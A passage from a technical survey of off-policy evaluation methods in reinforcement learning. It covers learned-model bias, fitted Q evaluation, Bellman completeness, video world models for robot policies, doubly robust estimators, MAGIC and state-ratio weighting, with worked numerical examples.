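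So the bias of a learned model grows at most quadratically with the horizon and then levels off near the maximum reward, whereas the variance of importance weights grows exponentially. But, as with a single decision, more logged data does not remove the bias of a model that is too simple.

### When errors cancel, and when they blow up

Both bounds assume that all errors have the same sign. Unrolling the recursion above without taking absolute values gives the exact error, which is the sum of (P − P̂)V_{k−1} over the steps of the run, averaged over the states that the target policy visits in the simulation. Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course present this expression in discounted form. Its positive and negative terms can cancel, so a model that is too optimistic about some pages and too pessimistic about others can still give an accurate total.

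A term is also zero when the model mistakes one state for another of equal value. For example, a simulator can get the wording of every product page wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the agent would do equally well from the wrong page. The bias is so large in the two-state case because the error is always in the same direction and is never corrected.

For robots and other physical systems, total variation is too strict a measure. A model that predicts a single position for a gripper, a tenth of a millimetre from the true one, gives the true position no probability at all. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore bounds the distance between real and predicted states. If one-step predictions are off by at most ε, and the real dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step, then under a fixed sequence of actions the error after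 k steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1})

With L = 1, the error grows at most linearly. With L = 0.9, differences shrink over time and the error never exceeds 10ε. With L = 1.1, the bound is about 1,160ε after fifty steps, so an unstable system can again lead to exponential growth, this time in the error of the predicted state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues in 2018.

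In some learned simulators, the bias levels off. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) compares free-running predictions with a reference simulator on two networks. On a power grid, the model overcounted by 1.6% at the first step, 3.2% at the fifth and 3.3% at the tenth. On the other network, the bias stayed at about 0.1%. Ten steps is not a long run. But an operator who only wants to find the best of several candidates can tolerate a constant offset like the 3%, because it raises all their scores alike.

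### Good predictions on the log, bad ones where the new policy goes

The lemma requires the model to be accurate wherever the target policy goes, but the operator can check it only on logged data. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that the accuracy of a model learned from stored experience is known only on average over that experience. If the new policy visits some page fifty times as often as the old one did, an error on that page counts fifty times as much in the estimate as in the validation loss.

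Suppose we add a rule to the running example, with T = 20, that a run earns nothing if the agent takes the first action 18 or more times. As before, four out of five logs of 1,000 runs contain no such run. A model fitted to a log without one will predict further runs of the old policy almost perfectly, and will value the new policy at 11.2, as before. But the new policy triggers the rule in 68% of its runs, so its true value is about 3.4, less than half of what the old policy earns.

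Broader logs make learned models more accurate. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained the same robot world model on two datasets that shared 200 expert demonstrations. One dataset added 1,000 episodes from an early version of the policy that still behaved in varied ways, and the other added 1,000 from the final, narrower version. On held-out episodes from many versions of the policy, the model trained on the broader data had lower error at all three predicted steps, on both tasks. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on expert data alone had much larger errors on the states that agents met at test time. It adds that these errors overstate the damage, because an agent can still act correctly in a badly predicted state. A good production agent is likely to produce narrow logs precisely because it is good, which makes it harder for its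 operator to train an accurate model.

The operator can look for likely errors by fitting several models to the same log and checking where their predictions diverge, though this can miss errors that the models share. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) goes further and stops a simulated run once the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. For evaluation, the rewards after the stopping point must then be estimated some other way.

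### Fitted Q evaluation

A value function can supply that estimate, or replace the simulator altogether. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It must agree with itself from one step to the next:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π) ]

where Q^π(s′, π) is the average of Q^π(s′, a′) over the actions that π would choose in s′. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turned this equation into a series of ordinary regressions, which they called fitted Q evaluation:

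1. Choose a class of functions F, such as the neural networks of a given shape, and start with any Q_0 in it.
2. For each logged step, compute the target y = r + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π).
3. Fit Q_k to predict y from (s, a) by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then average Q_K(s_1, π) over the starting states.

The algorithm evaluates π's choices only in states that appear in the log, and like the simulator it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. With γ = 1, Q_0 = 0 and K = T, the function Q_k estimates the total reward over k steps. In the running example, the first round assigns the two actions their success rates of 0.6 and 0.2. The second adds the 0.56 that π earns at the next step, giving 1.16 and 0.76, and after twenty rounds the estimate of π's value is 11.2. Pooling all the logged decisions in the previous section gave the same estimate, with the same standard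 error of about 0.09.

Now suppose that the regression in round k leaves an error e_k. It enters the targets of round k+1, averaged over the next state and π's next action, and the following rounds pass it on:

error of Q_k = e_k + γ × (average error of Q_{k−1} at the next step)

If the error in each round is at most η everywhere, the final error is at most Tη, or η/(1−γ) with discounting. Regression errors tend to grow with k because the targets do, so this bound is less mild than it looks next to the simulation lemma. If the reward is 1 at every step and the fitted values are 1% too low in every round, the estimate after 100 rounds is 63 instead of 100, the same as in Lobel and Parr's worst case.

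The regression also keeps errors small only on average over the log, while the errors that matter are those along π's path. The bound of Le and colleagues shows both effects. For a large enough log, and after enough rounds for the influence of Q_0 to fade, the error is at most about

γ^{1/2}/(1−γ)^{3/2} × √β × (2d + ε)

Here ε is the statistical error, which shrinks with the square root of the log's size. β measures how much more often a policy could visit states and actions, at any future step, than they appear in the log. d is the largest error F makes in representing a regression target, even with unlimited data. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is about 1,000, so even with perfect coverage (β = 1), d = 0.001 allows an error of 2 on a value of at most 100. On tasks like the one from Guo and colleagues, where a run succeeds only if every action is right, β grows exponentially with the horizon.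 Fitted Q evaluation also cannot learn about a reward that never appears in the log.

In their own tests on a small grid world, the method matched the best estimators that combine a value function with importance weights. They also tested it on a car-racing game, where the state is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and a run can last 1,000 steps. With about 1,500 logged runs, it was clearly more accurate than those estimators and per-decision importance sampling. Repeated one-step backups can still fail on long tasks, at least when the aim is to learn a policy rather than evaluate one. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared learned values with the true ones on a long task and found large accumulated errors, which larger networks and lower learning rates did little or nothing to reduce.

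### Bellman completeness

In the bound above, d is zero if F satisfies Bellman completeness, meaning that for every f in F, the function E[r + γ f(s′, π)] also belongs to F. Realizability, which requires only that F contain the true Q-function, is not enough, because the early rounds have to fit targets built from wrong Q-functions.

A two-state example shows what can happen without it. State A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. Let F contain the functions that assign θ to A and 2θ to B, for any number θ. The true values are in F, with θ = 0. But if the current guess is θ, the target is 2γθ in both states, and no function in F takes the same nonzero value twice. When the log contains equally many steps from A and from B, least squares compromises on

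θ_new = (6/5) γ θ

With γ = 0.99, θ grows by a factor of 1.188 per round, so it rises from 1 to more than 5,000 after fifty rounds, even though the log has no noise and covers every state. Jiang and Xie call this possibility of divergence a very serious problem. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) describes completeness as the condition that keeps approximation errors from multiplying at each stage.

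Giving A and B separate numbers would fix the example, and a table with one entry for every state-action pair is always complete. Completeness is hard to guarantee for other function classes. A richer F makes realizability easier to satisfy, but each function added to F creates a new target that F must also contain. Switching to a larger network may therefore break completeness, and the operator generally cannot measure d from the log. Completeness is not strictly necessary, though. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) gives problems where the iteration is stable without it.

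The mix of states in the log matters too. If steps from A make up only 1% of the data, as they would in hundred-step runs that start in A, the factor drops to 0.992 and θ shrinks to zero. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) uses this effect by weighting the logged states in each regression in proportion to how often the target policy would visit them. Its error bound multiplies the failure of completeness by the error in those weights, so the failure does little harm if the weights are accurate, but the operator has to estimate them.

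### Generating segments instead of single steps

Errors build up when a model's predictions become its next inputs, so one remedy is to feed them back less often. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a realistic sample remains. The model generates a segment of several states and actions at once, and the last state of each segment becomes the starting point of the next. Segments of eight steps worked best, and at that length a run of 768 steps needs 96 segments instead of 768 separate predictions.

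The diffusion model learns from the log, so without correction it generates segments typical of the behaviour policy. To correct this, the method nudges each segment during denoising towards actions that are likely under the target policy and away from actions that are likely under the behaviour policy. Suppose that the behaviour policy takes one of two actions 80% of the time and the target policy takes it 20% of the time. Without the second nudge, the two policies' probabilities are multiplied, giving 0.8 × 0.2 for that action and 0.2 × 0.8 for the other, an even split that matches neither policy. Dividing by the behaviour policy's probabilities restores the target policy's split of 20 to 80. In practice, Goli and colleagues apply only part of this correction, because the full one can produce impossible segments, so some bias towards the behaviour policy remains.

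Their error bound still grows exponentially, but with the segment length w instead of T. If no one-step ratio exceeds 1.8, as in the running example, the factor for 8-step segments is 1.8^8, or about 110. For whole runs of 768 steps, it would be 1.8^768, a number with 197 digits. The bound assumes that the model accurately reproduces segments of the old policy's behaviour.

Goli and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with runs of 768 steps and ten target policies per robot, and on two simpler control tasks. It beat all six alternatives in 11 of 15 comparisons across tasks and accuracy measures. They also varied the horizon on one robot. The table gives the logarithm of the root mean squared error, so lower values are better.

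| Horizon | Fitted Q evaluation | Importance sampling | One-step model | Whole-run diffusion | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −2.23 | −3.82 | −3.66 | −3.65 | −4.34 |
| 256 | −1.36 | −2.04 | −2.98 | −3.03 | −3.19 |
| 512 | −0.99 | −1.19 | −2.17 | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| 768 | −0.81 | −0.94 | −1.56 | −1.82 | −1.99 |
| 1,000 | −0.69 | −0.81 | −1.24 | −1.45 | −1.61 |

STITCH-OPE has the lowest error at every horizon, but that error still rises about fifteenfold from 128 to 1,000 steps if the reported logarithms are natural. Part of the increase is due to scale, since the longer runs can earn about five times as much discounted reward. The one-step model's error is 1.2 to 2 times as large as STITCH-OPE's, and this ratio shows no clear trend as the horizon grows. In this test, joining segments reduced the error by a roughly constant factor but did not stop it from accumulating. The nudging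 also relies on gradients with respect to the action, which exist for a motor's torque but would take further work to obtain for a line of text.

### Robot policies in video world models

Robotics researchers have gone furthest in testing learned simulators against reality. Their simulator is a world model that generates video. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and predicts the images that follow. The policy then chooses the robot's next movements from these predicted images, and the two steps repeat until the end of the run.

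*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapted Google's Veo video generator in this way and used it to compare eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. People judged success in the generated videos, which covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including tests in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were consistently too low. Correlation does not detect this bias, because a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1. The runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team names consistent generation over a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

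The more recent *WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) generates longer runs, up to 60 seconds of video. Its model keeps recent images in detail and older ones in compressed form. Part of its training uses its own imperfect output as context, so that it learns to continue after its own errors. When the team ran the same policy in the model and on a real robot, the outcomes agreed well, and the model ranked different versions of the policy consistently with the real trials. A model with good overall agreement can still overestimate a weak policy. If it showed one in ten real failures as a success, a policy that always fails would get a 10% success rate.

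*Mem-World* (2026) shows the effect of length by comparing two simulators on five tasks of increasing duration. It reports a correlation of 0.97 with real success rates for its own model, which has a memory for parts of the scene that leave the camera's view. An earlier model, Ctrl-World, reached 0.85, mainly because it did badly on the long tasks.

The direction of the bias varies between simulators, so there is no standard correction. The Veo simulator underestimated success rates, while *DreamTrue* (2026) found that the models it used for comparison tended to show failed grasps as successful. Its own model, trained further to follow the robot's actions faithfully, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real trials. A model can also produce a correct success rate because its errors offset each other.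 *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models whose success rates agreed well with the reference could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when.

Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, but its model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance. The policies never had to react to generated images, so errors in the video could not affect their actions. No such sequence exists for a policy that has never run. The policies in these tests also tend to resemble those that produced the training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

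## Doubly robust estimators, 2011 to 2018: what combining the two methods repairs

A learned model gives a stable estimate that can be wrong, while importance weights give one that is right on average but can vary widely. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Statisticians had worked with such estimators since the 1970s, for problems like surveys with missing responses. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied them to policies that make a single decision.

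### Correcting a model on one decision

Let R̂(s, a) be the model's predicted reward, and let V̂(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) R̂(s, a) be its prediction for the target policy. The estimator is

v̂_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ V̂(s_i) + ρ_i (r_i − R̂(s_i, a_i)) ]

The first term is the direct method, and the second applies importance sampling to the model's errors instead of to the rewards. The faulty model from the running example puts the success rate of the first action at 50% when it is really 60%, so the direct method returns 0.47. In the log of 1,000 decisions, the first action succeeded 300 times, while the model predicted 250. The 50 extra successes have a weight of 1.8 each, so they add 90/1,000 = 0.09, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.56.

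The variance for one logged decision is 0.66 with plain weighting, 0.40 with this faulty model and 0.39 with a perfect one. The remaining 0.39 comes from randomness in whether an action succeeds, which no model can predict.

The name refers to what happens when the operator has to guess the old policy's probabilities as well. Write μ̂ for the guess, Δ = R̂ − R for the model's error, and δ = 1 − μ/μ̂ for the relative error in the probabilities. The model term overshoots the true value by the average of Δ under π, and the correction takes back the average of (1 − δ)Δ. What remains is

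E[v̂_DR] − v(π) = E_π[ Δ × δ ]

The bias is zero if either error is zero, and small if both are moderate. Suppose the faulty model is used with a log that records the first action's probability as 0.55 instead of 0.5. The direct method's estimate is then too low by 0.09 and the plain weighting estimate by 0.047, but the doubly robust estimate is too low by only 0.008.

Dudík and colleagues tested the combination on nine classification datasets, which they turned into one-step decision problems. The action was to choose a label, the log recorded only whether one randomly chosen label was right, and the task was to estimate a classifier's error rate. On a handwriting dataset with 26 letters, the root mean squared error was 0.213 for a linear reward model, 0.049 for importance weighting and 0.030 for the combination. The combination had the lowest error, or tied for it, on eight of the nine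 datasets. On the ninth, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.015 for plain weighting. In a second test, on visits to an internet portal by about 4 million users, it reduced the error of plain weighting by 13.6% on average, a modest gain in a one-step setting, where weights are seldom extreme.

### The same correction at every step

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to longer runs by treating each step as a one-step problem whose "reward" includes everything that follows. Let X_t be the estimate, from one logged run, of the value from step t onwards. Start with X_{T+1} = 0 and work backwards:

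X_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t ( r_t + γ X_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) )

Here Q̂ is a fitted Q-function, and V̂(s) is its average over the actions of π. The final estimate is the mean of X_1 over the logged runs. With Q̂ = 0 the recursion reduces to per-decision importance sampling. Written out in full, it is

X_1 = V̂(s_1) + Σ_t γ^{t−1} ρ_{1:t} [ r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

The bracketed term compares what happened at step t with what the value function predicted. The cumulative ratio still multiplies this term, so the product of ratios remains in the estimator.

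To see why the estimator is unbiased, start at the end of the run and suppose that X_{t+1} already has the right mean, V(s_{t+1}).

If the behaviour probabilities are right, the average of ρ_t Q̂(s_t, a_t) over the old policy's actions is

Σ_a μ(a|s_t) × [π(a|s_t)/μ(a|s_t)] × Q̂(s_t, a) = V̂(s_t)

The two terms that contain the fitted function therefore cancel on average, however inaccurate the function is. The remaining term, ρ_t (r_t + γX_{t+1}), has mean V(s_t).

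If the value function is correct instead, r_t + γX_{t+1} has mean Q(s_t, a_t), so the bracket in the recursion has mean zero for every action. The mean of X_t is then V̂(s_t) = V(s_t), whatever ratio multiplies the bracket.

When both the value model and the estimated probabilities are wrong, the bias is a sum over steps. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) gives the term for step t as the product of Δ and δ at that step, multiplied by μ/μ̂ for every earlier step. Small errors in the probabilities can therefore compound. If μ/μ̂ is 1.02 for each action the new policy typically takes, the factor after a hundred steps is about 7.

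The operator must fit Q̂ on different runs from those used in the correction, because a function's errors will be smaller on the runs it was fitted to than on new ones. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the log into parts, correct each part using a function fitted on the others, and average the results.

### What a good value function removes

An operator who logged the old agent's probabilities already has an unbiased estimator in plain importance sampling. The reason to add a value function is to lower the variance. If the reward and the next state are independent given the action, the variance of Jiang and Li's estimator for one run is

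Σ_t γ^{2(t−1)} E_μ[ ρ_{1:t−1}² × ( A_t + B_t + C_t ) ]

- A_t is the variance of V(s_t) given everything up to the previous action, so it measures chance in where the environment sends the agent.
- B_t is the variance of ρ_t Δ(s_t, a_t) given the state, where Δ is now Q̂ − Q.
- C_t is ρ_t² times the variance of the reward.

Only B_t depends on the fitted function, and a perfect function makes it zero. The other two terms remain, and the squared cumulative ratio multiplies them at every step.

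In the running example the state never changes, so A_t is zero and all the unavoidable randomness comes from the rewards. With three steps and a perfect value function, the variance is 0.392 + 0.643 + 1.054 = 2.09, where each term is 1.64 times the one before. The table compares this variance with those for other value functions. It also gives the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 runs of 20 steps, for which the true value is 11.2.

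| Value function | Variance of one run, T = 3 | Standard error, 1,000 runs, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.09 | 3.5 |
| First action at 50% instead of 60% | 2.21 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 per remaining step, whatever the action | 2.58 | 4.4 |
| None (per-decision importance sampling) | 6.36 | 9.1 |
| Three times the true values | 19.2 | 17.2 |

Even a mediocre value function gives most of the benefit. The third row uses only the old policy's average reward, and it halves the standard error. Values that are double the true ones give the same standard error as using no value function, and worse values increase it. The estimate stays unbiased in every case.

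Even with a perfect value function, the standard error is 3.5 at T = 20, compared with 0.09 for pooling the successes of each action. The variance still grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. The variance would be zero only if the environment were deterministic, with each action always earning exactly 0.6 or 0.2. The value function would then predict every run exactly, so the weights would have no prediction errors to multiply.

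### A lower bound for problems in which no two histories meet

A better estimator might be able to remove the other two terms as well. Jiang and Li proved that this is impossible in general. They considered problems in which the state is the whole history of observations and actions, so that possible runs form a tree whose branches never rejoin. For simplicity there is no discount, and the only reward comes at the end. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimators, then says that n logged runs give

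Var(v̂) ≥ (1/n) Σ_{t=1}^{T+1} E_μ[ ρ_{1:t−1}² × Var_t(V(s_t)) ]

V(s_t) is the new policy's expected reward after the history s_t, and Var_t is its variance given the history up to the previous action. This variance measures how much the next observation can raise or lower the expected outcome. The first term covers chance in the starting situation, and the last covers chance in the final reward. The squared ratio comes from how often the log covers each branch of the tree. If the old policy reaches a branch with probability P_μ and the new one with P_π, the log contains about nP_μ observations of what happens next on that branch, while the new policy's value weights the branch by P_π. The branch therefore contributes P_π²/(nP_μ) = (P_μ/n)(P_π/P_μ)² times the variance there, where P_π/P_μ is the cumulative ratio.

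This sum equals the variance of the doubly robust estimator with a perfect value function, so no unbiased estimator can have lower variance. The sum grows exponentially with the horizon if some randomness remains late in the run. If the final reward has variance at least σ² regardless of what came before, the last term alone is at least σ² E_μ[ρ_{1:T}²], or σ² × 1.64^T in the running example.

Suppose the agent in the example sees each success as it happens and collects the total at the end, and the operator does not assume that the steps are alike. For 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, the lower bound on the standard error of an unbiased estimator is then about 5,800, although the total can never exceed 50. An estimator that ignored the log and always returned 25 would be far more accurate, but it is biased, so the bound does not apply to it.

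The bound also depends on what the operator is willing to assume. Jiang and Li chose the tree because it assumes almost nothing, and every further assumption makes the estimate less credible. The tree also naturally describes a language-model agent that acts on its full history. Such an agent still faces the exponential growth in conversations with people, but avoids it if its environment is nearly deterministic, as a simple website may be, because Var_t(V(s_t)) is then close to zero after the first step.

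In an appendix, Jiang and Li consider the case where different histories can lead to the same state. The bound keeps its form, but a single ratio replaces the product of ratios. This ratio is the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at a given step under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old policy. It need not grow with the horizon. Later estimators use this ratio, including double reinforcement learning and the method in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019).

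### Tests on a car, a boat and a mailing list

Jiang and Li's main experiment used mountain car with 5,000 logged runs of a random policy. Runs typically last about 400 steps, which was too long for importance sampling, so they made each action last four steps and set the horizon to 100. They compared four target policies, which ranged from very different from the random policy to fairly close to it. With the best division of the log between fitting and correcting, the doubly robust estimator beat both per-decision importance sampling and its weighted version on all four policies, even when those two methods used the whole log. In a sailing problem with 2,500 runs, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator on two of the four policies.

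Thomas and Brunskill later pointed out that the model alone tended to be more accurate than the doubly robust estimator in these experiments.

For a third test, Jiang and Li used a simulator fitted to 3,754 records of a charity's mailings to potential donors, each 22 steps long. They modified the estimator to also remove the variance caused by random transitions. Instead of Q̂(s_t, a_t), the modified estimator subtracts the predicted reward plus γV̂ of the state that actually came next. It is close to unbiased only if the model's transition probabilities are nearly right. The bound on its bias is proportional to the transition error, the horizon T and the largest predicted value, so it can grow with T², as in the simulation lemma. The transition model in this test was almost perfect by design, and the modified estimator was the most accurate for every target policy.

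They also used the estimates to decide when to replace an old policy, accepting a candidate only if its estimated value, minus a multiple of the standard error, exceeded the old policy's value. Importance sampling rejected almost any candidate that differed much from the old policy. The doubly robust estimator accepted more of the good candidates, and with 5,000 runs it was no worse at rejecting deliberately bad ones.

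### Normalised weights and MAGIC

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas and Brunskill, accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Its weighted doubly robust estimator normalises the weights as weighted importance sampling does, but separately at each step:

w_t^{(i)} = ρ_{1:t}^{(i)} / Σ_j ρ_{1:t}^{(j)}

The bias again disappears as the log grows. If the value function is perfect, the bias is zero for a log of any size, because the errors then average to zero whatever the weights.

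Two small problems show when this works. In the first, ModelFail, the agent's first action determines whether it receives +1 or −1 at the second step, but the agent cannot tell the states apart. A model fitted to these observations finds no connection between action and reward, so it gives every policy the same positive value, although the target policy's true value is about −0.76. More data did not help the model. The weighted estimator's mean squared error fell orders of magnitude below the model's and to about a tenth of the unweighted version's.

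In the second problem, ModelWin, the model is easy to learn, but each reward is +1 or −1 depending on a random transition. Runs have 20 steps, and at every other step the old policy chooses one action 73% of the time, while the new policy chooses the other action equally often. By the end of a run, the mean squared importance weight is about 1,600. Even a perfect value function cannot predict the individual rewards, so the weights amplify the unpredictable part. The model alone had about a tenth of the error of any weighted method.

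The operator usually does not know which kind of problem the log comes from. MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", tries to work it out from the data in four steps:

1. Compute a series of estimates g_0, g_1, …, g_T, where g_j starts from the model's prediction and applies the weighted corrections only up to step j. So g_0 is the pure model and g_T is the weighted doubly robust estimator.
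2. Estimate how much the g_j vary, and how far they vary together, from the differences between runs. Call this covariance matrix Ω̂.
3. Estimate the bias of each g_j. Bootstrap g_T and take the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The estimated bias b̂_j is the distance from g_j to this interval, or zero if g_j lies inside.
4. Choose non-negative weights x_0, …, x_T that sum to 1 and minimise xᵀ(Ω̂ + b̂b̂ᵀ)x, the estimated squared error of the blend.

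For example, suppose the model's estimate has a variance of 0.01 and an estimated bias of 0.5, while the fully corrected estimate has a variance of 0.25 and no bias. If the two are independent, the best blend gives the model 49% of the weight and has a mean squared error of 0.13, about half that of either estimate alone.

With few runs the interval is wide, so most estimated biases are zero and the blend gives the most weight to the estimate that varies least, usually the model's. As more runs are logged, the interval narrows around the true value and a biased model loses its weight. Thomas and Brunskill proved that the blend converges to the true value if the importance weights are bounded.

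MAGIC followed the better of the two methods on both problems, though imperfectly on ModelWin. Another test joined the two problems end to end, so the model was wrong early in the run and right later. On this test, a blend of only g_0 and g_T had about ten times the error of full MAGIC, and all earlier methods had 100 to 1,000 times its error.

Step 3 is the weak point because it uses the weighted estimate to check the model for bias. On long runs, a bootstrap interval based on importance weights can be narrow and still miss the true value, and MAGIC would then treat a correct model as biased. Thomas and Brunskill acknowledge a related problem with step 2. When the average weight in the log is close to zero, the sample covariance does not reflect the high true variance.

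### Fitting the value function for the job

Farajtabar and colleagues changed how the operator fits Q̂. Ordinary regression minimises prediction error over the log, but some errors inflate the variance of the final estimate much more than others. Their "more robust" estimator chooses the Q̂ that minimises this variance directly.

The difference is clearest for one decision and a target policy that always takes the same action in a given state. If the old policy took that action with probability μ, an error of Δ in its predicted value adds Δ²(1 − μ)/μ to the variance. The action appears in the log with probability μ, so the regression should weight each logged case by (1 − μ)/μ². This weight is 2 for an action that the old policy took half the time and 90 for one that it took 10% of the time, while the ordinary importance weights would be 2 and 10.

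The table shows the errors that Farajtabar and colleagues report with the largest log for each problem.

| Problem | Runs | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelFail | 512 | 0.072 | 0.395 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| ModelWin | 512 | 0.062 | 0.556 | 0.897 | 0.668 |
| Maze | 2,048 | 1.776 | 0.897 | 0.393 | 0.313 |
| Mountain car | 2,048 | 10.92 | 2.51 | 2.76 | 2.17 |
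| Cart pole | 512 | 3.80 | 0.310 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

The new fit lowered the error of the doubly robust estimator on all five problems, by between 7% and 26%. On ModelWin, both versions did worse than plain importance sampling, and the direct method had by far the lowest error. A simpler change reduced the error more on two problems. Weighting the regression towards the target policy's behaviour, instead of ignoring that policy altogether, cut the doubly robust error from 0.334 to 0.048 on ModelFail and from 8.3 to 2.76 on mountain car. The lower figures are the ones in the table for the estimator without variance minimisation.

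For longer runs, the regression weight at step t includes the square of ρ_{1:t−1}, and the returns that the value function is fitted to are also importance-weighted. In the running example at T = 20, a few runs would dominate the fit of the later steps. The method therefore needs the most data to fit its value function on long tasks, which are also the tasks where a good value function would help most.

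## Weighting states instead of trajectories, 2017 to 2022: how the exponential growth can be avoided

Even with a perfect value function, the doubly robust estimator multiplies unpredictable rewards by the product of all the ratios so far. That product depends on the path a run took to its current state. In a Markov environment, the path doesn't affect what happens next, so an estimator can replace the product with a single state ratio, which is how often the target policy visits the state divided by how often the behaviour policy does.

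Hallak and Mannor estimated this ratio in 2017 as a step towards learning value functions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used it to estimate a policy's value directly, and gave the curse its name.

### From whole runs to single visits

Let d^π(s) be the share of its steps that the target policy spends in state s, and d^μ(s) the same share for the behaviour policy. (With discounting, later steps count for less.) The state ratio is w(s) = d^π(s)/d^μ(s), and the target policy's expected reward per step is

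E_{d^π}[r] = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s) π(a|s) r(s,a) = E_{d^μ}[ w(s) × ρ(s,a) × r ]

where ρ(s,a) is the usual one-step ratio. Each logged step now counts as a separate observation, and its weight has two factors at any horizon. The first corrects for how often the agent gets to the state, the second for what it does there.

The state ratio is also an average of cumulative ratios. Consider all the routes h by which a run can reach state s at step t. A route appears in the log with probability P_μ(h) and has weight P_π(h)/P_μ(h), so the average weight of the runs that reach s is

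Σ_h P_μ(h) × [P_π(h)/P_μ(h)] / d_t^μ(s) = d_t^π(s)/d_t^μ(s)

where d_t is the distribution of states at step t. Weighting by states therefore averages away the differences between routes.

Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a ring that has an odd number of states. At each step the agent moves one place clockwise, which earns 1, or one place counterclockwise, which earns nothing. The old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.9, and the new one moves counterclockwise with probability 0.9. A clockwise move has ratio 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and a counterclockwise move has ratio 9, so the mean squared ratio is

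0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11

The mean squared trajectory weight is 8.11^T, or 1.2 billion at T = 10 and about 8 × 10^90 at T = 100. But both policies visit every state on the ring equally often in the long run, so w(s) = 1 everywhere and the weight of a step is its one-step ratio, whose mean square is 8.11 at every horizon. One logged run of 100 steps is enough to estimate the new policy's reward of 0.1 per step with a standard error of 0.003. If counterclockwise moves earned the reward instead, the new policy would be worth 0.9 per step and the standard error would be 0.27, which is much larger but still shrinks as the run gets longer.

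Long-run ratios don't apply to short runs, where an operator needs a separate ratio for each step because the state probabilities are still changing. For example, on a ring of three states with a fixed starting point, the old policy has a probability of 0.81 of being two places clockwise after two moves, and the new policy has a probability of 0.01, so the ratio for that state is 1/81. After twenty moves, the ratios for all three states are within 20% of 1.

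### The balance equation

On the ring, symmetry gives the ratio for free. Usually the operator has to estimate it without ever having seen the new policy run. Liu, Tang and colleagues start from the fact that, in the long run, an agent must enter a state as often as it is there:

d^π(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

Replacing d^π with w × d^μ and π with ρ × μ, then dividing by d^μ(s′), gives

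w(s′) = E_μ[ w(s) ρ(s,a) | the next state is s′ ]

The right-hand side is an average over logged steps that end in s′. If the target policy has a single long-run distribution and the old policy visits every state, only the true ratio and its multiples satisfy this equation in all states.

For example, suppose a shopping agent moves between a search page and a product page. The old agent leaves its current page half the time, so it spends half its steps on each. The new agent leaves the search page 90% of the time and the product page 30% of the time. The ratios are 0.2 for staying on the search page, 1.8 for leaving it, 0.6 for leaving the product page and 1.4 for staying there. The two balance equations are

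w(search) = ½ [ 0.2 w(search) + 0.6 w(product) ]

w(product) = ½ [ 1.8 w(search) + 1.4 w(product) ]

If the weights must average 1, the solution is w(search) = 0.5 and w(product) = 1.5. The new agent would spend a quarter of its steps on the search page and three quarters on the product page, though no logged run needs to have this split.

Hallak and Mannor solved equations of this kind by stochastic approximation, adjusting the estimates a little after each logged step. This method is hard to extend to continuous states, because the log rarely contains two steps that end in the same state, so there is usually nothing to average.

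### Test functions and the kernel

Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the conditional average by multiplying the imbalance of each step by a test function f of the state it ends in, and averaging over the whole log:

L(w, f) = E_μ[ (w(s) ρ(s,a) − w(s′)) × f(s′) ]

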